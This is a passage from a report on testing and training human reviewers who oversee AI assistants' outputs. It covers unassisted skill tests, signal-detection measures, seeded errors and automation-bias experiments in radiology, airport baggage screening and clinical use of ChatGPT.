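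Trattner has simulated the theory but not tested it on people. The simulation used 1,000 sets of assumed values, with 24 practice claims over three weekly sessions and a test 90 days later. The baseline was practice with copyable answers from an assistant that was always right and was described that way. Compared with this baseline, the typical gain was 5.8 points from forcing checks, 3.6 from an assistant that made errors and 2.4 from a warning alone. These figures follow from the assumptions, so they are not evidence for them. The model is also built so that the difference disappears under forced checking.

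### Other accounts of the same learning

Trattner compares the theory with eight alternatives, which disagree about what teaches people. The table shows their predictions for unassisted judgement months later. The last three columns give effects relative to an always-right assistant on the same kind of task.

| Account | What people learn from | A warning about errors, verdicts copyable | Actual errors, verdicts copyable | Actual errors, checks forced |
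|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification Learning Theory | Each check they make | Better | Better | No difference |
| Depth of processing | Checks, and more so when doubt makes them more thorough | Better | Better | Slightly better |
| General engagement | Effort of any kind | Better | Better | Slightly better |
| Error-driven learning | Corrections of the assistant's errors | No difference | Better | Better |
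| Two routes | Demanding tasks and corrected errors, separately | No difference | Better | Better |
| Task demands only | Tasks that make them work out the answer | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Explanations | Every explanation, whether or not they checked first | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Remembered answers | Nothing that helps with new claims | No difference | No difference | No difference |
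| Response tendencies | Nothing, but they become warier | More rejections | More rejections | More rejections |

Depth of processing is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. In Trattner's simulation, even if doubt doubled what people learned from each claim, a warning would add only about 0.9 points once the task forced people to check. An experiment would need about 2,100 people in each group to rule out a one-point difference.

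Greater wariness is easier to detect, as long as the test includes sound claims, because people who have only become more suspicious will also reject more of those.

The theory may fit beginners least well. They often learn a lot from studying worked examples, so reading an explanation could teach them nearly as much as checking an answer, and the predicted advantage of a fallible assistant would almost disappear. The health-claim experiment is also evidence against the theory, since judging the evidence first should have led people to check more and so learn more. The experiment doesn't refute the theory, because people could still guess and the two conditions differed in other ways.

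People also don't learn from an assistant's errors just by being exposed to them. GPT Base often misled the Turkish students, and they learned less than students who had no chatbot. Trattner's theory assumes that a correct explanation immediately exposes every error. But a reviewer who approves a faulty change on an assistant's advice may not hear about it for months, and an unnoticed error gives them no reason to check the next verdict more carefully.

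## Which of a reviewer's skills can be tested without the assistant?

An organisation can test most of a reviewer's skills with the assistant switched off. It needs the assistant running only to test whether the reviewer trusts it at the right times and resists its wrong advice. But good tests exist for only some of these skills. The best evidence is for tests of finding errors, and researchers have found that scores on even these tests are only loosely related to performance at work.

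### The parts of a review

To catch the missing permission check in the earlier code change, a reviewer has to know that customer records need such a check (domain knowledge) and notice that this change lacks one (finding the error). The code may include a comment that another module does the checking, so the reviewer has to weigh that evidence. Then they have to trace the fault to its cause, judge how likely they are to be right, and decide whether to reject the change or pass it to a security specialist.

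In the table, a validated test is one whose scores researchers have compared with how well the same people do the real job.

| Skill | How to test it without the assistant | State of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Questions about the subject | Many professions have exams, but these don't show whether someone will notice a fault |
| Finding an error | New cases, some faulty and some sound | Validated for mammogram readers, with a weak link to their work |
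| Weighing evidence | A fixed set of evidence to judge | Experiments use such tests, but apparently nobody has validated one for reviewers |
| Locating the cause | Marking the faulty place and explaining the fault | Mammogram readers mark the tumour, but code and claims have little that is comparable |
| Judging one's own certainty | Giving the probability that each answer is right | Good scoring rules, but apparently no validated test for reviewers |
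| Knowing when to escalate | Offering "refer" as a third answer | Apparently no validated test |

These parts need separate scores because people can get one right and another wrong. Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, point out that a doctor can sense that a mammogram (a breast X-ray) shows cancer without locating it. Similarly, a code reviewer might reject a faulty change because of a harmless oddity elsewhere in it, and a test that records only the verdict would count this as a catch. Asking reviewers to mark the faulty line and explain what could go wrong prevents that. The debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested something similar, though only for one Python library.

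Certainty is fairly easy to score. Trattner suggests asking people for the probability that their answer is right and calculating the Brier score, which is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time but always claims to be 90 percent sure scores 0.25, and would score 0.21 by claiming 70 percent. Someone who is right 90 percent of the time and says so scores 0.09, so the Brier score also rewards accuracy, and testers should report the share of right answers next to it. A slider from "guessing" to "certain" isn't enough, because its points may not correspond to particular probabilities.

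Whether to escalate depends on how certain the reviewer is and how much harm a mistake would do. If a missed fault does as much harm as 20 referrals to a specialist, the reviewer should refer any change with more than a 5 percent chance of being faulty. A test could score each answer by the harm it would do. In cancer and baggage screening, flagging a case already means referring it for further examination, so tests in those fields measure finding and escalating together.

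Trust in the assistant needs a different kind of test, in which the assistant is sometimes wrong. Trattner recommends making its advice right on some cases and wrong on others, regardless of how hard each case is, and reporting responses to right and wrong advice separately. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about AI systems that write, defend and attack software, suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is wrong, which would help show whether someone is approving its work without really reviewing it.

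Comparing these results with the unassisted score helps to distinguish a lack of skill from deference to the assistant. Suppose a reviewer finds half of the missing permission checks when working alone, but only a fifth when the assistant has wrongly passed the change. This reviewer had the skill but deferred. A reviewer who finds a fifth in both conditions lacks the skill, and a warning about deference won't help them.

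### How to build an unassisted test

Gan and Gan recommend starting with the kind of error reviewers must catch, how quickly they must catch it, and what information they would still have without the assistant. The test should then use cases the reviewers haven't seen, with independently established answers.

*Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers*, a study of Australian radiologists, describes a test of 60 mammograms, 20 with cancer and 40 without. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and each woman with a normal mammogram was also clear at her next screening two years later. Most code changes and factual claims have no test as conclusive as a biopsy, but several experts can judge each case separately, and Trattner advises recording where they disagree.

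Trattner also suggests grading new cases by how much they differ from the practice cases. For someone who practised on health claims, a near case is another health claim that depends on the same kind of evidence, and a far case is a political claim that requires the same method. A reviewer who does well only on near cases may have learned the examples better than the method.

Natural errors are often too rare to fill a test, so testers can add known errors, called seeded errors, to work they have otherwise verified. Software engineers have long planted faults to check whether their automated tests catch them, and reactor operators face simulated emergencies for a similar reason. Gan and Gan warn that seeded errors measure only how well reviewers detect the kinds of errors that testers plant. A reviewer who catches every missing permission check may still miss a wrong currency conversion.

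The test also needs cases without errors, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Britain's breast-screening service faced a similar problem when its readers were recalling a growing number of healthy women for further tests. In October 2021 its test scheme, PERFORMS, offered an optional set of cases designed to help readers recognise features that don't need a recall. Chen, James and colleagues (2023) report in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* that 409 readers examined the set. The 317 who also took the ordinary tests before and after it had a significantly lower recall rate afterwards.

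Testers must specify which other resources reviewers may use. Judging a claim from memory and judging it with a search engine are different skills, and either can count as unassisted if no AI supplies the judgement. If reviewers would still have the company's documentation during an outage, they should have it in the test. The test must ban other chatbots as well as the usual assistant, and testers who run it online need some way to check that people comply. Scores from the self-search group in the Althea study are hard to interpret because nobody knows what those participants used.

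A delay before testing helps to separate lasting skill from fresh memory and from tiredness after a long session. Trattner gives 7 to 14 days as an example, with later tests as well for tools professionals use repeatedly. Each test needs new cases, but if the second set is easier, reviewers will seem to have improved. One solution is to give half the reviewers set A first and the other half set B first. Testers should also record how long each decision takes, since a correct answer that arrives after the deadline is of little use.

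### From test answers to d′

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 faulty and 100 sound code changes without the assistant. They catch 50 of the faulty ones and wrongly flag 5 of the sound ones. Their sensitivity index is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = z(0.50) − z(0.05) = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645

Half of the standard normal curve lies below 0, and 5 percent of it lies below −1.645.

Suppose that with the assistant, the same reviewer catches 91.1 percent of faults at the same false-alarm rate, like the organisation in Gan and Gan's simulation. The reviewer's d′ is then 2.993.

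Because the squares of d′ add in that model, subtracting one from the other isolates what the assistant contributed:

assistant's contribution = 2.993² − 1.645² = 6.25

Testers can check this figure by scoring the assistant alone on the same cases. If its own d′² is also 6.25, the reviewer is using all of the assistant's information. But if the reviewer catches only 83 percent of faults with its help, the assistant's contribution is about 4.05, which is about 2.2 short. The reviewer may be deferring to the assistant and ignoring their own evidence, or the two may be noticing the same things. An assistant that reports only "pass" or "fail" also leaves out how close each case was. The shortfall measures the combined effect of these problems, but not how much each one contributes.

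These calculations need a lot of cases. The usual approximation for the standard error of d′ is:

standard error² = H(1 − H) / (n₁ × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n₀ × φ(z(F))²)

H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of faulty and sound cases, and φ is the height of the normal curve at that point. For the unassisted reviewer, the first term is 0.016 and the second is 0.045, so the square root of their sum is about 0.25.

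A 95 percent interval for the reviewer's d′ therefore runs from about 1.16 to 2.13. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a reviewer at the lower end would catch just under a third of faults, and one at the upper end just over two thirds. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases, because the false-alarm rate is estimated from only five false alarms. With 400 sound cases instead of 100, the standard error would fall to 0.16.

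So 100 cases of each kind are enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches half of the faults alone from one who catches 90 percent, but not to track a gradual decline. In Gan and Gan's example, one period without practice or training lowers d′² by 0.37, which would reduce the catch rate from 50 to about 45 percent, and a test of this size would probably miss it. The missing 2.2 in the example above could also be due to chance, since the standard error of the assistant's contribution is about 1.8. An organisation will usually have to combine results from many reviewers or wait longer between tests. It has to decide separately how much skill to hold in reserve.

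### When reviewers become more willing to flag

In baggage screening, d′ changes when people become more willing to flag bags, though ideally it would depend only on how well they tell cases apart. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) analysed the decisions of 31 airport security officers on 128 X-ray images, half of them with a prohibited item. The officers decided either as they normally would or, when told to, with a lower threshold for flagging a bag. Their d′ was lower when they used the lower threshold.

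The formula for d′ assumes that faulty cases vary as much as sound ones in how suspicious they look. Prohibited items probably vary more, because some are obvious and others are very hard to recognise. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting a second measure that allows for this:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of the sound cases divided by the spread of the faulty ones. If s is 1, d_a equals d′. An s of 0.6 fitted the 31 officers' decisions, and a second experiment with 124 officers gave 0.5.

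The choice of measure could change what an organisation concludes about its reviewers. Suppose s is also 0.6 for code review, and our reviewer starts flagging more changes, raising their false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent. With no change in ability, their catch rate would rise from 50 to about 68.5 percent, but their d′ would fall from 1.645 to 1.32, which would look like lost skill. In Gan and Gan's model, where s is 1, the catch rate would rise to 78.9 percent, so accepting more false alarms during an outage may help less than they calculate.

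Nobody seems to have measured s for code or claims. Testers can estimate it by asking reviewers how confident they are, because each confidence level gives another pair of hit and false-alarm rates.

### What assistance adds now and what it leaves behind

Scores with and without the assistant describe what reviewers can do today. To find out how earlier work with the assistant changed their ability, an organisation has to compare them with people who practised differently. Trattner proposes measuring both effects:

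Epistemic Transfer Effect = later unassisted accuracy after practice with AI − later unassisted accuracy after a different activity

Tool-Removal Cost = current accuracy with the AI − current accuracy without it, after the same practice

In the first comparison, everyone takes the same delayed test on new claims, and only their earlier practice differs. In the second, everyone has practised in the same way, and they judge a randomly assigned set of new claims with the tool and the rest without it. The name "Tool-Removal Cost" is slightly misleading, because finding one doesn't show that anyone has lost skill or become dependent.

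Trattner gives a made-up example in which people later judge 70 percent of new claims correctly after practising with AI, 70 percent after practising alone, and 60 percent after no practice. The Epistemic Transfer Effect is therefore zero compared with practising alone and +10 points compared with no practice. Trattner calls the first result "verification on loan", because the tool adds 20 points while people have it but leaves them no better prepared than practising alone would have.

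The Tool-Removal Cost would also be 20 points if practice with AI had left people at 50 percent alone and 70 percent with the tool, a much worse result. The Epistemic Transfer Effect distinguishes these cases, but by itself it doesn't show whether the tool is useful now or is making current judgements worse.

The Althea study compared AI users with people who had read unrelated news, which measures an Epistemic Transfer Effect relative to no practice. It found no clear difference, but that doesn't show the two groups are equivalent. Trattner says that to claim equivalence, researchers should choose a margin in advance, such as five points, and show that the interval for the difference lies inside it.

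Measuring the Tool-Removal Cost can also affect the later test, because people get more advice on the claims they judge with the tool and more practice on those they judge without it. Trattner's solution is to have a randomly chosen part of each group skip the immediate test. Neither measure shows whether experienced reviewers have become worse, because that requires their own earlier unassisted scores on equally hard cases.

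### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airports already use seeded errors to test security officers during ordinary work. Officers rarely see a real bomb or gun, so they get little feedback on whether they would spot one. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer flags it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a hit rate of 88 percent at one European airport and cites earlier studies with rates of about 80 and 90 percent. At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum hit rate to have remedial training and pass an image test before they return to screening.

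The hit rate leaves out false alarms. An officer could raise it just by sending more bags for a hand search, so a high rate may reflect caution as much as skill. A software company that copied the method should record false alarms too.

Planted images can also look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of them. In 24 percent, the weapon was in an implausible position, such as passing through the heel of a shoe or lying at an odd angle to everything else. In 26 percent, the scene was unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where anyone would see it. Overall, 34 percent of the images had at least one of these problems, including 65 percent of those with the weapon among loose items in a tray and 8 percent of those with it in a bag.

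If officers learn to look for these flaws, their hit rate will overstate how well they find real weapons. The study doesn't show how often that happens, because the officers knew that every image contained a planted item. They rated only 14 percent of the images as artificial in general. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose because two thirds of the images looked realistic. They may be right, but the study didn't compare how well officers detect planted weapons and real ones.

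Planting unannounced errors in daily work measures what reviewers normally catch, whereas an announced test measures what they can catch when they know there are errors to find. Planting errors also changes the work, because people flag less when threats are rare, and planted threats make them more common. To measure unassisted competence this way, a software company would have to switch the assistant off for some of the work and remove every planted error before release.

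### Test sets for mammogram readers

Breast screening has the best evidence on whether unassisted test scores predict performance at work. It uses tests partly because poor performance takes a long time to show up in routine work. According to *Look how far we have come*, a review of breast-screening education, about 8 to 15 of every 1,000 women screened in rich countries have cancer, and an audit can take several years to collect enough cases to classify a reader's performance. In the UK, every reader takes the PERFORMS test of sixty difficult cases twice a year.

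Chen, James and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography in a test-set based*, compared the test results of 536 readers in England with their work over three years. Two people read each mammogram there, so the researchers could count the cancers that the first reader missed and the second found. Readers who missed more cancers in the test also tended to miss more at work, with a correlation of 0.228. This is almost certainly not due to chance, but test results account for only about 5 percent of the variation between readers at work. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the test "accurately reflects" real performance is therefore too strong.

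The true correlation is probably stronger than 0.228, because the figures from work are so noisy. A reader who does the required minimum of 1,500 first readings a year would see about 36 cancers in three years, at a rate of 8 per 1,000, and luck could easily change how many of these they miss. The figures also leave out cancers that both readers missed. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) covered 447 readers. Those who did well at work on both detecting cancers and avoiding needless recalls had higher test scores than those who did badly on both. A low score is therefore a good reason to look more closely at someone's work, but not enough to judge them incompetent.

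The choice of score also matters. Qenam and colleagues followed 41 Australian readers from two years before their first test to two years after it, and looked at which test scores predicted a rise in the number of cancers they found at work. The rise correlated positively with the share of cancers they caught in the test (0.688), negatively with the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared (−0.528), and hardly at all with the area under the ROC curve (0.071), which measures how well someone tells cancers from healthy cases across all possible thresholds.

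These results suggest that the readers who improved were mainly more willing to flag cases. In the test, their median catch rate was 92.5 percent, but they wrongly flagged 33.5 percent of healthy cases. The other readers caught 85 percent and wrongly flagged 17 percent. The formula above gives a d′ of about 1.87 for those who improved and 1.99 for the rest, so there is no sign that the first group was better at telling cancers from healthy cases. The first group did locate more of the cancers, with a median of 79 percent against 61 percent. They had started with lower detection rates at work, so some would probably have improved anyway.

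People may behave differently in a test because nothing they decide will affect a patient. In *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), nine experienced radiologists re-read, in a laboratory, mammograms they had previously read in the clinic. They had performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. If reviewers of AI outputs are similar, a test may underestimate how well they work and exaggerate the differences between them.

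### Do planted errors predict the detection of natural ones?

The cancers in the mammogram tests were real, so those results support testing reviewers on errors that occurred naturally, but they don't show that invented errors work equally well. An AI system may make plausible mistakes that testers wouldn't think to plant.

Ghanem proposes a ratio that could help to check this:

ratio = share of the AI's own errors that reviewers miss / share of independently planted errors that they miss

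The ratio was originally meant to show whether a code reviewer tends to fail in the same places as the AI that wrote the code. It also shows whether planted errors are a fair substitute for natural ones. They are if the ratio is 1, but a ratio above 1 means that reviewers catch fewer natural errors than their test scores suggest.

The ratio of the miss rate for natural faults to the miss rate for planted ones can exceed 1 even if every planted fault is realistic. Suppose half of a company's code changes are simple and half are complex. The AI makes a fault in 2 percent of the simple changes and 10 percent of the complex ones, and reviewers miss 10 percent of the faults in simple changes and 50 percent of those in complex ones. If testers plant equal numbers of faults in both, reviewers will miss 30 percent of the planted faults. But five out of six natural faults are in complex changes, so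 reviewers will miss 43 percent of the natural faults. The ratio is 1.44, and a test score of 70 percent corresponds to a real catch rate of 57 percent.

Planting faults where the AI tends to make them would correct this error. Organisations could also reuse the AI's past mistakes, as long as the reviewers haven't seen them. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each kind of fault and measuring it again whenever the AI model changes, since a new model may make different mistakes.

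Reviewers' performance is much harder to measure on natural errors than on planted ones. An organisation knows about a natural error only if somebody eventually finds it, perhaps through a customer complaint or a slow independent review. It can't count the errors that everyone missed, which are likely to be the hardest to spot, so the miss rate it measures will tend to be too low.

Ghanem suggests regularly measuring a reviewer's competence by the share of planted errors they catch without assistance, but presents this measure as part of a protocol and reports no results for human reviewers. Without such results, scores on planted errors are more useful for comparing reviewers, or tracking the same reviewers over time, than for estimating how many real errors they will catch.

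## Can training stop reviewers from deferring to the assistant?

Training can get people to check an assistant's advice more often, but there is little evidence that it stops them from following wrong advice. Letting trainees experience an assistant's failures works better than warning them, though they may become careful only about the kind of failure they have seen. Changing how and when reviewers see the assistant's verdict can also reduce deference.

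The problem here is automation bias, so such training is of use only to reviewers who already have the skill to find the error.

### Experts defer too

Researchers were pessimistic about training well before chatbots. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of people working with automated aids. According to Gan and Gan's summary, the review found that both experts and novices were prone to automation bias, and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it.

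The review also suggests why instructions fail. People check automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention. A code reviewer can believe that the tool needs checking and still skip the check when thirty changes are waiting. But the review doesn't show that training is useless, since training that fails to prevent a bias may still reduce it.

Expertise in the job seems to help somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

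| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong suggestions, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital with a fairly reliable system would have trouble telling from its ordinary records which doctors could catch the system's mistakes. However, the suggestions were simulated, and wrong in 30 percent of the later cases, so these figures may not apply in a real clinic.

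*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found much less automation bias at the higher of two training levels (odds ratio 0.09). The sample was very small, and the residents read descriptions of cases instead of images. Neither study tested a course on resisting AI. Experienced doctors know more about mammograms, which gives them better grounds for disagreeing with the AI.

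### Meeting the failures in training

The best-known training experiment is by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008). Twenty-four people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended how to handle them. The researchers measured how well people checked the aid by recording how much of the relevant information each person looked up before acting on a recommendation. Trattner reports that people who had experienced the aid's failures in training checked its advice more than those who had only heard that it could fail.

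The training reduced the problem, but people still didn't check everything they should have. Those who checked least were also more likely to follow a false recommendation. This doesn't establish that more checking would have helped them, because people who check carefully may differ in other ways, such as understanding the process better. Checking also has to involve thought, since a reviewer can open a file without paying attention to it, as Bainbridge's plant operators did when filling in their logs.

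A related experiment found that the benefit depended on the type of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey again had 24 people run a simulated process. This time, some trained with an aid that occasionally failed to raise an alarm, while the others were only told that it might. Those who had experienced missed alarms relied less on the alarms afterwards and overlooked fewer faults that the aid hadn't flagged. But they checked its diagnoses no more than the others did and were just as likely to follow a wrong one. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

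If this pattern holds for code review, a trainee who has seen the assistant overlook several missing permission checks will look harder at changes it hasn't flagged. The same trainee may still believe the assistant when it says that another module does the checking. This matters because wrong advice can do more damage than missing advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, found that wrong advice reduced people's accuracy much more than missing advice when an aid first failed after a run of correct performance.

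Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report in *Misuse of automation* that failures make a strong impression. They varied how long people used an aid before it failed and whether this was the first failure they had encountered. But the impression may not last. In *Experience of Automation Failures in Training*, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people with an aid that either was fully reliable, misdiagnosed faults or missed them, and tested them a week later. The groups' different levels of trust converged during the test. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were especially prone to follow a wrong diagnosis, which again suggests that experiencing one kind of failure does little to prepare people for another.

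### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

In a more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

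Doctors with the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones averaged 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95 percent interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors with the flawed recommendations also put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the other group.

These averages probably understate the harm done by each error, because three of the flawed group's six cases contained no errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points came entirely from the other three, where it would have been about 23 points.

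The trial shows that flawed advice from ChatGPT can still sway doctors after 20 hours of training. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so it can't show whether the training helped, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. To measure the course's effect, the researchers would have needed to assign some doctors to take it and others not to, then give both groups right and wrong advice. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

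An organisation can infer little from a certificate in AI literacy about how someone will respond to a wrong verdict from the assistant. Gan and Gan similarly argue that, for skills in general, counting course hours does not establish that people have learned anything. Medical schools are starting to add practice to lectures. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI, then worked with a chatbot built into a web application.

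### Rewards and immediate feedback

Perhaps people defer because being right doesn't matter enough to them, or because they never learn that the advice was wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested both possibilities in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, known for problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

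Participants could consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half of the questions. Hidden instructions made it give right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others. Compared with working without AI, accuracy in the first experiment was about 25 points higher when the chatbot was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after it had misled them. Across the experiments, people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 percent of the time and overruled it 19.7 percent of the time, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

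In the third experiment, participants earned money for right answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. They did better overall, but a faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy. Shaw and Nave suggest that rewards and feedback may weaken deference somewhat. Real reviewers seldom get such quick feedback, so they have less chance to learn from a bad verdict.

The figures from the first experiment also show how easily an organisation could overlook the problem. Suppose the assistant is right with probability r, and the two effects stay the same whatever r is. The average change in accuracy is then:

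25r − 15(1 − r)

Average accuracy would stay the same if the assistant were right 37.5 percent of the time (r = 0.375), and would rise if it were right more often. A manager who watched only the average would then see an improvement, even though people had become worse at catching the assistant's mistakes.

The experiments used puzzles, and a professional who knows the subject may be harder to mislead. People with higher fluid intelligence scores deferred less, as did people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who trusted AI less. However, the experiments don't show that lowering someone's trust would improve their judgement.

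### Judging before seeing the verdict

Another approach is to change the procedure so that deferring takes a deliberate step. The reviewer first examines the output and records a verdict, preferably with a reason and a level of confidence. The reviewer then sees the assistant's verdict and can keep or change the original answer.

Trattner cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) as evidence that this reduces overreliance. The experiment tested this and other "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people's habit of accepting the AI's answer. The other designs made people wait for the answer or ask for it. Taken together, the designs reduced overreliance more than adding explanations to the AI's recommendations did, but they didn't eliminate it.

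People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Reviewers who dislike a procedure may find ways around it, for example by entering "approve" every time to reveal the assistant's verdict. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so the reviewers most inclined to defer may benefit least. Reviewers also need more time if they have to form a full judgement on every output, which reduces the benefit of having an assistant.

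Answering first is useful because it gets reviewers to use the skill they already have. It did little for learning in Gajos and Mamykina's meal experiments, so it shouldn't be treated as a way to build skill.

It also gives the organisation a record of what the reviewer thought before the assistant had any influence. Two groups of cases are especially informative. If the reviewer was right at first and the assistant was wrong, switching to the assistant's answer is a harmful deferral. If the reviewer was wrong and the assistant was right, keeping the original answer is a rejection of good advice. For example, a reviewer who switches in 9 of 20 cases of the first kind and doesn't switch in 10 of 40 cases of the second has a harmful deferral rate of 45 percent and a rejection rate of 25 percent.

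These first verdicts can't replace a proper unassisted test, because reviewers know that help is coming and may put less effort into a judgement they can revise a minute later.

### Warnings that depend on the case

A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" gives a reviewer no way to tell which verdict to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, researchers gave six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations to 72 doctors trained to use AI. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score and colour were based on the average rating given by three language models from different families.

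The doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95 percent interval from 1.4 to 13.9. All the doctors had taken AI training, so this gain was on top of any effect of the training. The benchmark figure and the traffic light were shown together, so the trial can't show which of the two helped.

The light is another AI verdict that people can defer to. The researchers planted the errors, so the other three models had a fair chance of noticing them. But if all the models make the same mistake, the light could be green when the recommendation is wrong, and doctors who have come to rely on it might be even less likely to check.

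Showing the reasoning behind a recommendation gives people something to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with written radiology cases, found that doctors were better at finding and correcting a model's errors when its diagnosis came with the reasoning behind it. This could work for code too, if the explanation is specific. A reviewer can check a claim that another module handles permissions, whereas a bare "pass" leaves them little to check.

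### Too much suspicion

Reviewers can also reject advice that they should have accepted, and a course that makes them more suspicious will look like a success if it tests them only on wrong advice. Consider a reviewer who rejects 40 percent of the assistant's wrong verdicts and 5 percent of its right ones. If we treat wrong verdicts as the faults to find, the sensitivity index is:

d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.05) = −0.25 + 1.645 ≈ 1.39

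Suppose a course makes this reviewer warier but no better at telling wrong verdicts from right ones. The reviewer's rejection rate rises to 20 percent for right verdicts and, with the same d′, to about 71 percent for wrong ones. The second increase would look impressive in a test made up only of the assistant's mistakes.

Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If it is wrong 20 percent of the time, then in 1,000 cases the warier reviewer rejects about 62 more of the wrong verdicts and 120 more of the right ones, or about two needless rejections for each extra error caught. If it is wrong 1 percent of the time, the reviewer rejects only 3 more of the wrong verdicts and almost 150 more of the right ones. Being warier could still make sense in the second case if a missed error would be catastrophic, but not for most software.

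Deferring is sometimes the right decision, even in a case where the assistant turns out to be wrong. Suppose a reviewer is 70 percent sure that a change is sound, and an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time on changes like this one says it is faulty. If the two make their errors independently, the odds that the change is faulty are:

(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 3.9

The probability that the assistant is right is then about 79 percent, so the reviewer should defer to it, or at least look again. For a reviewer who was 95 percent sure, the probability is only 32 percent, so that reviewer should not defer. In this simple model, the better verdict comes from whichever of the two is more likely to be right about the case. Reviewers can follow that rule only if they know how reliable they and the assistant are on different kinds of case. Teaching them this is more useful than teaching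 general distrust.

The traffic light trial partly avoided rewarding doctors for mere suspicion, because half of the recommendations were sound and rejecting those too would have lowered the overall score.

### What to teach in the assisted part of a course

Trainees should practise on each important kind of failure, because experience with one doesn't seem to prepare them for the others. For a code assistant, these include faults it missed, false alarms, and convincing but false explanations. Trainees should also see plenty of sound advice. After each case, they should find out whether the assistant was right and what evidence would have shown this. The cases could come from the assistant's record, so that trainees also learn where it tends to go wrong.

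Reviewers who have learned only that the assistant is fallible still have to guess which of its verdicts to doubt. They also need a way to check, such as tracing how a customer number reaches a database query. Research on misinformation suggests that teaching people methods of checking may also have longer-lasting effects than warning them. Trattner notes that the benefits of media-literacy training and similar measures faded within weeks or months where researchers had followed them up. But people who had learned rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, through school lessons or a podcast, still benefited a year later. None of these studies concerned deference to AI, so they are only a reason to try teaching reviewers methods of checking.

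Training can teach reviewers what to check and give them some experience of being misled, but it can't give them the time to check or independent evidence to check against. It also can't stop a long run of correct verdicts from making them less careful again. The organisation has to address these problems through workloads, the design of the assistant and occasional planted errors.

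## In what order should unassisted and assisted practice come?

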